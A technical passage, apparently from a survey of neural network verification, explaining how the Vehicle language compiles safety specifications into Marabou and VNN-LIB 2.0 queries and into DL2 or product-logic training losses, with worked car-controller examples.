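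A later experiment evaluated the whole method more fairly because it counted only new sentences inside boxes that Marabou had proved. The researchers used a stronger language model to rephrase the sentences and discarded variants whose vectors lay too far from the original. Without special training, the proved boxes held 58.82% of the new medical variants and 2.85% of the robot variants. With the full method, they held 70.6% and 21.65%, so most robot variants still fell outside any proved box.

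The effect on ordinary performance depended on the encoder. With Sentence-BERT, the F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases) fell slightly on robot questions, from 93.44% to 91.48%, and rose slightly on medical ones. With the largest encoder tested, the F1 score on robot questions fell from 91.77% to 77.24%.

The embedding error was very low. At worst, 3 of 3,400 robot boxes contained a sentence from the wrong class, and no medical box did. One such sentence was "You a chump", a variant of a question that has nothing to do with robots. A verifier can correctly prove that the classifier treats everything in such a box as a robot question, even though the classifier is wrong about that sentence.

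This measure probably understates the problem, because it only counts sentences derived from the opposite class. Some rephrasings of genuine robot questions also change their meaning. In one reported example, the writer says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two people checked 50 rephrasings of robot questions. One judged that 10 no longer belonged to the class and the other that 12 did not, though they often disagreed about which. Sentences like these helped to determine the boxes, so the boxes may include the wrong meanings without adding to the measured error. Discarding variants with distant vectors removes some of these sentences, but it relies on the same encoder whose ability to represent meaning is in doubt.

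### Images

Images are easy to encode because pixels are already numbers, and every point in the permitted range is a valid image, even if it looks like noise. The difficulty is in $\Phi$. An engineer might want a car's camera system to report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Such a condition would make the network largely unnecessary. Daggitt and colleagues accept that this makes Vehicle difficult to apply to vision or language.

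Engineers usually fall back on local robustness around known images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the requirement should ideally cover the inputs the network will meet in operation, but that in most cases no precise definition of this set exists. Engineers therefore use small boxes around the training images instead. A proof then covers slightly altered versions of those images, but not a pedestrian in a new street. Larger boxes do not solve this because, as Casadio and colleagues point out, they can include distortions in which nobody would recognise the original.

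### Which encodings a specification language can handle

Vehicle handles an encoding well when the inputs are measured quantities and $e$ is linear, as with rescaling. For example, *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from the concentration of the drug in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification states its conditions in clinical units and loads the rescaling figures from a file, so that it uses the same scaling as the training data.

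The requirement itself needed more care. If $c$ is the current concentration and $f(c)$ the new dose, the peak concentration must stay within the safe limit:

$$c + K f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $K$ depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. The condition is linear in $c$ and $f(c)$, as Vehicle requires, but the formula for $K$ contains exponentials, which Vehicle cannot express and whose values are generally irrational. Sirman and colleagues calculated upper and lower approximations outside Vehicle and passed them in as parameters. The proof remains valid only if these approximations make $K$ slightly too large. Because $K$ contains the difference between two exponentials, one must be rounded up and the other down, and which one is rounded up depends on whether absorption or elimination is faster. The paper's explanation reverses the two cases. This may be only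 an error in the text, but the same error in the parameters would weaken the guarantee, and the compiler could not detect it.

Non-linear encodings are harder because Vehicle cannot yet translate functions such as logarithms into a query. If a network receives the logarithm of a distance, an engineer can convert a simple upper or lower limit by hand, but must then keep the converted number consistent with the original.

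Another route is CAISAR's method of building parts of a specification into the network file. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives an example in which the new file also adds a small number to an input. The same approach could turn the car's rescaling into a first layer, so that the query would refer to metres directly. The CAISAR developers leave open how much of a specification should move into the network.

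Discrete inputs are manageable without false alarms only when there are few enough combinations to check separately.

Verifiers cannot yet handle learned encoders. In the experiments on sentences, the verifier checked only the small classifier, not the separate encoder $e$, which had between 22 million and 2.7 billion weights. Casadio and colleagues put the limit of the best verifier at tens of millions of weights, so it might eventually be possible to verify the smallest of these encoders. Even then, a specification language could state only that certain vectors, or certain listed sentences, receive the right class. It would still have no formula for the set of sentences that mean the same thing.

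## Compiling the specification into verifier queries

Marabou cannot take the car's specification as input because its queries contain only linear inequalities about the network's inputs and outputs. The compiler therefore has to express the car's requirement without functions, "for all" or quantities in metres. Daggitt and colleagues published the two queries that Vehicle generates for the car, so readers can check the calculation by hand. The compiler interleaves the steps below, but they are easier to follow one at a time.

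### Negating the requirement

The compiler first works out what a violation would be. The car's requirement has the form "for all $x$, if $A$ then $B$", where $A$ puts both readings within 3.25 metres of the centre line and $B$ limits the controller's response. It fails if some $x$ satisfies $A$ but not $B$:

$$\neg\,\forall x.\,(A \Rightarrow B) \;\equiv\; \exists x.\,(A \wedge \neg B)$$

$B$ consists of two inequalities, $-1.25 < s$ and $s < 1.25$, where $s$ is the controller's output plus $2x_0 - x_1$. Breaking either one is enough, so $\neg B$ is

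$$s \le -1.25 \;\vee\; s \ge 1.25$$

The strict inequalities become non-strict because a value of exactly 1.25 breaks the requirement. A property that starts with `exists` needs no negation, because a solution is the example the engineer is looking for.

### Unfolding the program

The specification expresses these inequalities through several functions. `safe` calls `onRoad` and `steersBack`, and `steersBack` calls `normalise`. The compiler runs the specification as far as it can without knowing the readings, a technique called *normalisation by evaluation*. It replaces each call with the function's definition and each `foreach` with the individual entries. For the car, this leaves six inequalities (four bounds on the readings and the two possible violations) and one call to the network.

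An `if` takes more work, because it can appear inside a sum. The compiler moves it outwards until it surrounds the whole comparison, then replaces it with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "(if $c$ then $a$ else $b$) is less than 1" becomes "($c$ and $a < 1$) or (not $c$ and $b < 1$)".

The call to the network is still there, and a query cannot call anything. In a query, the network appears only as variables for its inputs and outputs, and the verifier uses the network file to work out how they are related. The compiler therefore replaces the controller's output with a variable $y$, introduces $z_0$ and $z_1$ for the rescaled inputs, and records what the specification passed to the network:

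$$z_0 = \frac{x_0 + 4}{8}, \qquad z_1 = \frac{x_1 + 4}{8}$$

Some requirements involve several calls to the same network, such as the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output. The compiler gives each call its own variables, then merges any calls whose inputs turn out to be equal. Without this merging, the verifier would probably have to reason about a redundant copy of the whole network.

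### Replacing metres with network inputs

The constraints now mix readings in metres with the network's own variables, and the query may contain only the latter. Where an equation connects the two, the compiler uses *Gaussian elimination*, which means solving the equation for the unwanted variable and substituting the result everywhere else:

$$z_0 = \frac{x_0 + 4}{8} \;\Rightarrow\; x_0 = 8z_0 - 4$$

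$$x_0 \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; 8z_0 - 4 \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; z_0 \le 0.90625$$

The lower bound of −3.25 becomes 0.09375 in the same way, and $x_1$ has the same two bounds. Substituting both readings into $s$ gives

$$y + 2(8z_0 - 4) - (8z_1 - 4) = y + 16z_0 - 8z_1 - 4$$

The two possible violations are therefore $16z_0 - 8z_1 + y \le 2.75$ and $16z_0 - 8z_1 + y \ge 5.25$. Since they are alternatives, the compiler writes a separate query for each and repeats the four bounds in both. The published queries use `x0` and `x1` for the network inputs $z_0$ and $z_1$.

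| In metres | In network inputs | Published line | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0 \ge -3.25$ | $z_0 \ge 0.09375$ | `x0 >= 0.09375` | Both |
| $x_0 \le 3.25$ | $z_0 \le 0.90625$ | `x0 <= 0.90625` | Both |
| $x_1 \ge -3.25$ | $z_1 \ge 0.09375$ | `x1 >= 0.09375` | Both |
| $x_1 \le 3.25$ | $z_1 \le 0.90625$ | `x1 <= 0.90625` | Both |
| $s \le -1.25$ | $16z_0 - 8z_1 + y \le 2.75$ | `16.0x0 - 8.0x1 + y0 <= 2.75` | First |
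| $s \ge 1.25$ | $16z_0 - 8z_1 + y \ge 5.25$ | `-16.0x0 + 8.0x1 - y0 <= -5.25` | Second |

The hand calculation matches the published queries. The last line looks different only because the compiler has multiplied both sides by −1.

The queries are *equisatisfiable* with the negated requirement, meaning that some pair of readings in metres violates the requirement exactly when at least one of the two queries has a solution.

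### When there is no equation to solve

Gaussian elimination is enough for the car because both readings are network inputs, so each has an equation. A specification can also quantify over a variable that isn't a network input and has no equation to fix it. For example, the engineer could have left the shift in the wind, $d$, in the specification and required $|s + d| < 2.25$ for every $d$ between −1 and 1.

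For such variables the compiler uses *Fourier–Motzkin elimination*. It sorts the inequalities into lower and upper bounds on the unwanted variable, then requires every lower bound to be at most every upper bound. For the violation $s + d \ge 2.25$, the two steps are

$$-1 \le d, \qquad 2.25 - s \le d, \qquad d \le 1$$

$$-1 \le 1, \qquad 2.25 - s \le 1$$

The first inequality on the second line is always true, and the second inequality is $s \ge 1.25$, the same condition as before. The compiler has done part of the algebra that the engineer did by hand to turn a requirement about the road into one about the controller.

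Fourier–Motzkin elimination can produce a very large number of inequalities. Eliminating a variable with ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds produces 100 new ones. If the inequalities split evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next variable each time, a second elimination produces 2,500 and a third produces more than 1.5 million. *FMplex* (2023), a paper on solving systems of linear inequalities, describes the method's worst-case time and memory use as doubly exponential. The compiler therefore uses an equation whenever it finds one. Most specifications contain one, because people usually quantify over the network's inputs.

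### The query tree

Many properties need more than one query, so the compiler has to keep track of how the answers combine. It stores the queries as the leaves of a tree in which each branching point is an "and" or an "or".

An example in Vehicle's manual mixes the two quantifiers by requiring the network's output to be at least 0.5 for every input and at least 0.75 for some input. The first requirement becomes a query for an input whose output is below 0.5, and it holds if the query has no solution. The second becomes a query for an input whose output is at least 0.75, and it holds if the query has a solution. The compiler joins the two requirements with an "and", and marks which queries come from a negated "for all" so that Vehicle can interpret each answer correctly.

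For the car, a solution to either query shows that the controller fails, so a proof requires Marabou to rule out solutions to both. If Marabou rules out solutions to one query but runs out of time on the other, the property remains undecided. Vehicle saves the tree to disk along with each result.

The way an engineer phrases a requirement affects the number of queries. According to the manual, the number tends to rise with `if`, with "and" under a `forall`, and with "or" under an `exists`. An "and" under a `forall` can add queries because negation turns it into an "or". For example, "the right digit has the highest score" combines nine comparisons, one with each other digit, so its negation has nine alternatives that may each need a query. With 500 images, that would make 4,500 queries. The "and"s in the car's `onRoad` are also under a `forall`, but they are to the left of the arrow, where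 negation leaves them unchanged, so they add constraints to each query without adding queries.

"Or"s can also multiply the number of combinations, as the Yes/No inputs did, because each two-way choice joined by "and" doubles it. The compiler avoids some of this expansion. When it finds an equation for a variable on one side of an "and", it substitutes the solution into the other side without expanding the "or"s there.

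### Translating a counterexample back into metres

Suppose Marabou solves the second query with $z_0 = 0.9$, $z_1 = 0.5$ and $y = -5$. These numbers would mean little to somebody who knows about cars. Vehicle translates the solution back into the units of the specification, here by using the equations from the elimination step:

$$x_0 = 8(0.9) - 4 = 3.2, \qquad x_1 = 8(0.5) - 4 = 0$$

The sensor readings placed the car on the centre line and then, one step later, 3.2 metres to the side. The controller changed the sideways velocity by −5. The requirement allows only changes between −7.65 and −5.15 for these readings, so the controller steered back a little too weakly. An engineer can add similar situations to the training data.

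Fourier–Motzkin elimination leaves no equation for recovering the variables it removes, but any value between their remaining bounds is valid. In the version with the wind, this counterexample has $s = 1.4$, and any wind shift from 0.85 to 1 completes it.

### What the compiler rejects

Vehicle's language can express requirements that Marabou cannot check. The compiler rejects two kinds when an engineer tries to verify them.

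*Non-linear constraints* multiply quantified variables together, as in the manual's examples $x \cdot x > 2$ and $x \cdot y > 2$. A specification can still multiply constants, so it can square a parameter such as `epsilon`, whose value the compiler already knows. An engineer can sometimes rewrite a non-linear condition by hand. For instance, $x \cdot x > 2$ means that $x$ is above $\sqrt{2}$ or below $-\sqrt{2}$. Replacing $\sqrt{2}$ with 1.414, which is slightly smaller, is safe because it only enlarges the region that the condition covers.

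*Alternating quantifiers* occur when a "for all" contains a "there exists", or the reverse. Suppose the engineer wants the car's controller to be capable of every correction between −1 and 1:

```
reachable : Real -> Bool
reachable c = exists z . controller z ! 0 == c

@property
flexible : Bool
flexible = forall c . -1 <= c <= 1 => reachable c
```

A counterexample to this property would be a correction that the controller never makes. Marabou can search for a correction and a pair of readings that produces it. But to confirm that the controller never makes a correction of 0.3, for example, Marabou would have to rule out every pair of readings. That is a complete verification problem in itself, and 0.3 is only one of infinitely many candidates. No set of quantifier-free queries is equivalent to the property.

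Counting keywords does not reliably find such cases. A `forall` that contains "not `forall`" has alternating quantifiers even though `exists` never appears, because "not for all" means "there exists one that does not". Conversely, "for every input, one of the five outputs is at most 1" is acceptable, although it contains both quantifiers. The second quantifier ranges over only five outputs, so the compiler can expand it into five alternatives joined by "or".

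### How the type checker explains a rejection

Some of Vehicle's example specifications are more than 300 lines long, and the two conflicting quantifiers may be far apart in different functions. An error message that only reports unsupported quantifiers therefore helps little. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, found that the general-purpose solver Z3 produces such messages. Z3 simplifies the problem before checking it, and by then the information about what the user wrote is lost.

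Their solution uses the type checker. A type normally records what kind of value an expression has, such as a real number or a truth value. For this analysis, the compiler adds two further labels. The first is for linearity and has three values: constant, linear or non-linear. The second applies to truth values and records their quantifiers:

- none
- only `exists`
- only `forall`
- both, but neither inside the other
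- alternating

Each operation has a rule for combining labels. Adding two linear numbers or multiplying one by a constant gives a linear number, but multiplying two linear numbers gives a non-linear one. `not` swaps "only `exists`" and "only `forall`". Putting a `forall` around an expression labelled "only `exists`" gives "alternating".

Each label also records where in the file it came from. In the example above, the checker labels `reachable` "only `exists`" and stores the position of that quantifier. When `flexible` calls `reachable`, the checker adds the call to the record. When the checker reaches the outer `forall`, it changes the label to "alternating", and the record then contains everything needed for an error message. The published message for a similar specification gives the line and column of the inner quantifier, the function call that brought it in, and the position of the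 outer quantifier.

The checker infers these labels, so the engineer doesn't have to write them. It can also leave a function's label open until somebody calls the function. A function that squares its argument, for example, is harmless when the argument is a parameter but non-linear when it is a sensor reading, so the checker decides separately for each call.

The analysis is conservative and sometimes rejects a specification that Marabou could handle. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a two-entry list whose first entry is $x \cdot x$ and whose second is 0. A condition that uses only the second entry involves no multiplication, but the checker still labels it non-linear. They consider rejecting such specifications anyway, since they are fragile and the author can always rewrite them. They also consider running the analysis only after normal compilation has failed, so that the compiler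 never rejects a valid specification but sometimes explains a failure incorrectly. The second option seems better for engineers, who lose more from a needless rejection than from an occasional misleading message.

A better explanation does not make the rejected property verifiable, because Vehicle does not extend the class of specifications that Marabou supports, as Daggitt and colleagues emphasise. Given enough time, an engineer could verify anything that Vehicle can by writing Marabou's queries by hand. Successful compilation also does not guarantee that the verifier can handle the resulting queries. According to an older edition of Vehicle's manual, Vehicle does not check whether the verifier supports the network's layers, and verification can take hours or days. It is slowest when the network only just satisfies or violates the property.

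### Compiling for networks with many inputs

The car's network has two inputs, whereas one that takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. In a June talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) said that specifications for such networks can involve millions of variables and constraints. His goal was for compilation time to grow only in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs. He called this surprisingly challenging and described the existing algorithm as partial.

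Textbook Gaussian elimination would miss that goal. For $m$ unknowns and no helpful structure, it takes on the order of $m^3$ steps, or about 480 million for a 28-by-28 image and more than $10^{15}$ for the photograph. The compiler avoids this by treating a whole image as one variable. If the specification rescales every pixel in the same way, the compiler solves one equation between two tensors instead of 150,528 equations between numbers. It handles entries one by one only when it finds no constraint on the whole tensor.

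Vehicle's developers report that the algorithm is *asymptotically optimal* on benchmark specifications, meaning that no other algorithm's running time could grow more slowly as the network gets larger. For a box around an image, the best possible rate is proportional growth, since the compiler has to write down every bound. The result does not cover every specification, and one that relies heavily on Fourier–Motzkin elimination could still be very slow to compile.

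### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left undefined

Writing queries in VNN-LIB instead of Marabou's own format gives engineers a wider choice of verifiers, provided that each one interprets the query in the same way. The first version of the format did not ensure this. Roy and colleagues identify four gaps in VNN-LIB 1.0:

- It had no formal grammar, so developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants.
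- It allowed only one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. To compare two networks, people had to merge their files, as CAISAR does.
- It had no way to specify the type of number. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, but many verifiers treat them as functions on exact real numbers.
- It had no formal semantics, meaning a definition of the precise mathematical problem that a query stands for.

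The last gap was hard to close because a VNN-LIB query deliberately leaves the network in a separate ONNX file, so the query's meaning depends on what that file computes. ONNX has no formal semantics either, and it changes with each release. A working group formed in 2024 to define the semantics of part of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

### What version 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 2.0 (Roy et al., 2026) handles the dependence on ONNX with a *network theory*, a list of what any network file format must supply for a query to have a meaning. The list includes the available number types, a way to check that a network has inputs and outputs of the right type and size, the rules for arithmetic and comparison, and the mathematical function that each network computes. The definition of VNN-LIB refers only to this list, so if a later version of ONNX introduces a new number type, the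 network theory for ONNX has to change but VNN-LIB does not.

This gives a query an exact meaning, provided that someone has defined what the network file computes. No such definition exists yet for ONNX.

Queries in version 2.0 also declare their networks. After a line with the version number, the first of the car's two queries could look like this:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  Z real [2])
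  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= Z[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= Z[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= Z[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= Z[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 Z[0]) (* -8.0 Z[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The operator comes first, so `(<= a b)` means $a \le b$. In version 1.0, a variable was an input if its name began with X and an output if it began with Y. The new declarations state whether each tensor is an input or an output, and give its size and number type. A query cannot compare a whole-number variable with 0.5, or add a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one, even where the conversion would be safe.

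The special type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Anyone who uses it in a query accepts that rounding could make the answer wrong for the network as it actually runs. It is the natural type for Vehicle's queries because Vehicle's semantics and elimination steps assume real arithmetic. The car's bounds happen to be exact in binary (0.90625 is 29/32), but if the sensor's range were −5 to 5 metres, the upper bound would be 0.825, which a floating-point number can only approximate. Even with exact bounds, the network's own calculations may involve rounding.

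A query can now include several networks and specify that two of them come from the same file, or have the same structure but different weights. A verifier can then reuse its analysis of one network for the other. Queries can also constrain values inside a network. Verifiers do not have to support all of these features, so a query can be valid VNN-LIB even if none of an engineer's verifiers accept it. Other tools can check what a particular verifier accepts through a standard command-line interface.

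The formal semantics defines a query as a question about existence. Let $M$ be the networks supplied with the query, $X$ a choice of values for all their inputs, and $A$ the set of assertions. Then the query is satisfiable exactly when

$$\exists X.\; \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![a]\!]_{\Delta(M,X)}$$

Here $\Delta(M,X)$ is the table of values obtained by running the networks on $X$, and $[\![a]\!]$ is the truth value of assertion $a$ when the variables have those values. So the query has a solution if some choice of inputs makes every assertion true.

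### Why the compiler's correctness depends on this definition

For a property that starts with `forall`, the compiler is correct if the following statement holds for every specification $S$ that it accepts and every network $f$:

$$S \text{ is true of } f \iff \text{no query compiled from } S \text{ has a solution for } f$$

The left side requires a definition of what a Vehicle specification means, and the right side requires one for queries. Without the second definition, the statement isn't precise enough to prove. People could still test the compiler on examples, as with the car above, but each test covers only one specification.

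When Daggitt and colleagues proved the compiler sound, they had to write their own semantics for the queries as well as for Vehicle. The proof applies to a real verifier only if the verifier's developers interpret queries the same way. If the compiler's proof assumes real numbers and a verifier uses 32-bit numbers, each program can be correct by its own definition while the combined answer is wrong. A shared definition lets compiler and verifier developers prove their programs correct against the same semantics. To support such proofs, Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, which checks that the grammar, types and semantics fit together.

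## Compiling the specification into a training loss

Gradient descent cannot use a verifier query, because a true-or-false condition does not show whether a tiny change to a weight makes things slightly better or worse. Vehicle's tutorial *Property-Driven Training* gives the example of requiring the network's output to be greater than 2 when the input is 0. Outputs of 1.9 and −50 both fail, and both still fail after a tiny change. The number $2 - f(0)$ is more useful, because it is positive when the output is below 2 and falls steadily as the output rises.

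The compiler has to produce such a number, the logical loss, from a whole specification. It first separates the constraints on the inputs from the constraints on the network's behavior on those inputs, then turns the second group into arithmetic.

### Separating the region from the behaviour

The car's property is `forall x . onRoad x => steersBack x`. `onRoad` defines the region, a square in which both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, and `steersBack` defines the required behaviour. In a longer specification, constraints on the region and the behaviour may be spread across many functions. Daggitt and colleagues separate them with the type checker, which they also use to explain rejected queries. The compiler then attaches the region to the quantifier so that a search can use it, and translates only the behaviour into a loss.

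Translating the whole implication instead would work badly for the car. DL2, one of the two logics described below, treats "if $A$ then $B$" as "not $A$, or $B$", and multiplies the losses of the two alternatives. If the controller returns 0 when the readings are 3 and 1, the loss for the whole implication is about 56. If the first reading moves to 3.24, almost at the limit, the controller's error gets worse, but the loss drops to about 2.6 because "not on the road" is nearly true. Training would therefore give the least weight to the edge of the road, where a wrong correction matters most.

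*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) gives a related reason for the separation. When a program searches for a bad input, a loss that combines how far the input is outside the region with how far it is from a violation mixes numbers of very different sizes, and the search tends to reduce one and neglect the other. *DL2* therefore removes the region from the loss and keeps the search inside it by projection, as PGD does.

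Compiling a specification into a loss avoids much of the work that a verifier query requires. The compiler does not have to eliminate the readings in metres, because a loss can include `normalise` as ordinary arithmetic and gradients pass through it. A loss can also include non-linear constraints. According to Daggitt and colleagues, any well-typed specification can in principle become a loss if the engineer picks a suitable logic.

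### Turning the behaviour into arithmetic

The differentiable logic supplies a formula for each comparison and each logical word. The table gives the rules for DL2 and for product logic, which is one of the fuzzy logics. The DL2 rules come from Fischer and colleagues, and the product logic rules come from *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023). In the lower rows, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers the logic has already assigned to two statements.

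| | DL2 | Product logic |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 is true, larger is worse | 1 is true, 0 is false |
| $a \le b$ | $\max(a - b,\, 0)$ | $1 - \dfrac{\max(a-b,\,0)}{\lvert a\rvert + \lvert b\rvert + 0.05}$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | $A + B$ | $A \cdot B$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | $A \cdot B$ | $A + B - A \cdot B$ |
| Logical loss | The result itself | 1 minus the result |

DL2 translates "and" into a sum, which is zero only if both parts are zero, and "or" into a product, which is zero if either part is. It has no formula for "not", so it rewrites the statement until the "not" disappears. For example, "not $a \le b$" becomes "$b < a$". For a strict inequality such as $a < b$, DL2 adds a small constant to the loss when $a$ and $b$ are equal. The constant has no slope, so it makes little difference to training, and the calculations below leave it out.

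Take the car with readings $x_0 = 3$ and $x_1 = 1$, and let $y$ be the controller's output. The requirement is

$$-1.25 < y + 2(3) - 1 < 1.25$$

so $y$ must lie between −6.25 and −3.75. The car has just moved two metres towards the edge, and the controller has to turn it back firmly. DL2 gives

$$\max(-1.25 - (y+5),\,0) + \max((y+5) - 1.25,\,0)$$

At $y = 0$ the first term is 0 and the second is 3.75. Here are the results for four outputs. The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as $y$ increases, so gradient descent lowers $y$ where the slope is positive and raises it where the slope is negative.

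| Output $y$ | DL2 loss | DL2 slope | Product loss | Product slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −7 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

DL2's loss is the distance to the nearest acceptable output, and its gradient has the same magnitude however large the error. In product logic, the loss levels off as it approaches 1, so the outputs that violate the specification most get the smallest gradients.

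An output of −5 satisfies the requirement, so the logical loss leaves it alone. It would also leave −3.76 alone, which is only just acceptable. Neither logic rewards a safety margin, and the prediction loss is free to pull the output right up to the limit. (Some logics do not have such flat regions. One is Quantitative Linear Logic, which Flinkow and colleagues tested in 2026.)

The way the engineer writes the requirement also affects the two logics' losses differently. DL2 uses the absolute difference between two numbers, so writing the car's specification in centimetres would multiply its loss by 100. Product logic divides the difference by the size of the numbers. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan point out that it therefore treats $21 \le 20$ and $21{,}000 \le 20{,}000$ as roughly equal violations, which they find intuitive. But the division also makes the loss depend on which side of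 the inequality each term is on. If the engineer moved the readings to the other side and wrote the upper limit as $y < 1.25 - 2x_0 + x_1$, the product loss for an output of 0 would rise from 0.60 to 0.99. DL2's loss and the meaning of the verifier's queries would stay the same.

### Rules that are easy to get backwards

An overview table in Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 paper on property-driven training lists DL2's "and" as a product and its "or" as a sum, the reverse of the original. With those rules, the car's loss for an output of 0 would be $0 \times 3.75 = 0$. It would be zero for every other output too, since no number is both too low and too high, so the requirement would have no effect on training. The error is probably confined to the table, because their software improved a drone controller on a two-sided limit much like the car's, and a loss that was always zero could not have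 done that.

Vehicle's documentation has similar errors. The tutorial gives $f(0) - 2$ as the loss for "greater than 2", but minimising that would lower the output. Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* explains how to define a custom logic by supplying a formula for each operation, and in its example the loss for "equals" falls as the two numbers move apart. An engineer who used that example on a specification with an equality would train the network to violate the requirement, although the verifier queries from the same file would still be correct.

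In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) encoded six logics in the theorem prover Rocq to check claims about them by machine, and they too found errors in the published literature. Such errors are a good reason to let a compiler apply a fixed set of rules, provided somebody has checked the rules.

### The full objective

The loss calculated above is for one pair of readings, but the requirement covers the whole square. Training therefore uses the worst logical loss anywhere in the region and adds it to the prediction loss:

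$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},\hat{y})\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat{x}), \hat{y}) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x \in R(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}_\Phi(x, f_\theta) \Big]$$

Here $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ is a training example, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss and $\mathcal{L}_\Phi$ is the logical loss at the input $x$. The region $R(\hat{x})$ is the set of inputs that the requirement covers. For local robustness it is a small box around the example. For the car it is the same square whichever example the program is looking at. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the requirement counts against the data. (Some papers, including the 2025 one by Flinkow and colleagues, put $\lambda$ on the prediction loss and $1 - \lambda$ on the logical loss, so a large $\lambda$ there means the opposite.)

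The maximum represents "for all", because if the largest loss in the region is zero, every loss in it is zero. "There exists" becomes a minimum, because one input with zero loss is enough.

### Searching the region

Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a realistic network during training, so the program searches for it. The simplest method is to sample random points and keep the one with the highest value, but projected gradient descent (PGD) usually finds a higher one.

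An untrained controller that always returns 0 has a DL2 loss of 3.75 at readings of 3 and 1. The loss rises if $x_0$ increases or $x_1$ decreases, so a step of size 0.5 would move the readings to 3.5 and 0.5. Since 3.5 is outside the square, projection moves it back to 3.25, and the loss becomes 4.75. After five steps the readings are 3.25 and −1.5 and the loss is 6.75. After nine steps the search reaches the corner, at 3.25 and −3.25, where the loss is 8.5. No other pair in the square gives a higher loss, since the corner readings describe a car that has crossed the whole road in one step. The training program then holds these readings fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

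A search of five steps would have trained the controller on a milder case. The starting points also matter. At readings of 0 and 0, returning 0 is correct, so the loss and its slope are both zero and the search has no direction to follow. About a fifth of the square is flat in this way for this untrained controller, and the flat part grows as training succeeds. If the remaining violations occupied 1% of the square, ten random starting points would all miss them about 90% of the time.

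Fischer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by minimising the loss of the *negated* requirement, which is positive wherever the network behaves correctly and usually decreases towards a violation. But this loss reaches zero at the first violation the search finds, so it can't guide the search to a worse one.

### From small cubes to general boxes

Most training of this kind began with images, where the region is a small cube around each example and every pixel may change by the same amount. Such a region doesn't suit a controller, whose inputs may be a distance, an angle and a speed, and whose requirement may not refer to particular examples.

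Flinkow and colleagues generalise the method to boxes with separate lower and upper limits for each input. Their example comes from ACAS Xu, a set of experimental networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. One requirement applies when an intruder is at least about 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. These limits define three sides of a box. Inputs that the requirement does not mention keep their full range of values.

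In such situations, at least one of the network's four other possible pieces of advice must score higher than "clear of conflict", which is an "or" of four comparisons. DL2 multiplies the losses for these comparisons. If "clear of conflict" leads the others by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the loss is 24. It falls to zero as soon as any one of them overtakes "clear of conflict", so the loss does not prescribe which advice the network should give.

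The search changes very little. It picks starting points within the box's limits and, after each step, resets any coordinate that has passed a limit to that limit. Vehicle's default search also uses a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate.

A box cannot express a limit on one input that depends on another. The drone's original requirements included limits on its height that varied with its horizontal position, and Flinkow and colleagues had to replace them with fixed limits. The same problem arises with the car. An engineer might reasonably want to exclude the corner that the search found, because no car slides 6.5 metres sideways in one step. The condition $|x_0 - x_1| \le 2$ would exclude it, and Marabou could use this condition directly because it is linear, but the region it allows is a diagonal band across the square, not a box. DL2 can also project onto a few other shapes, such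 as spheres, but conditions that fit none of these shapes have to stay in the loss, with the drawbacks described earlier.

### What the engineer still has to choose

The requirement fixes the region and the limits on the output. Several settings outside the requirement affect the trained weights just as directly. The table compares the example and default settings in Vehicle's manual with those Flinkow and colleagues used for the drone.

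| Choice | Vehicle's manual | Drone experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable logic | DL2 or Vehicle's own | DL2 and several fuzzy logics |
| Balance between the losses | Fixed, half each | Adjusted automatically during training |
| Starting points for the search | 10 | 80 |
| Steps from each starting point | 5 | 50 |
| Size of weight updates (learning rate) | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Vehicle now has fewer built-in logics. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues listed DL2 and four fuzzy logics, including product logic, but engineers who want product logic now have to define it as a custom logic.

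The balance $\lambda$ is hard to set because the logics produce numbers of different sizes. At the readings used above, with an output of 0, DL2's slope is about sixteen times that of product logic, so the same $\lambda$ gives the requirement far more influence under DL2. In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tried 15 values of $\lambda$ for each combination of data, requirement and logic, with a full training run for each value. For one image collection, the best value was 0.4 with DL2 and 10 with one of the fuzzy rules for "if … then". They reported that shorter trial runs did not reliably predict the best value, and that a poor choice could make a logic expected to do badly beat one expected to do well. They considered the procedure too demanding for practical use.

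Later experiments set the balance automatically. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues chose $\lambda$ in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, so that neither loss drowns out the other:

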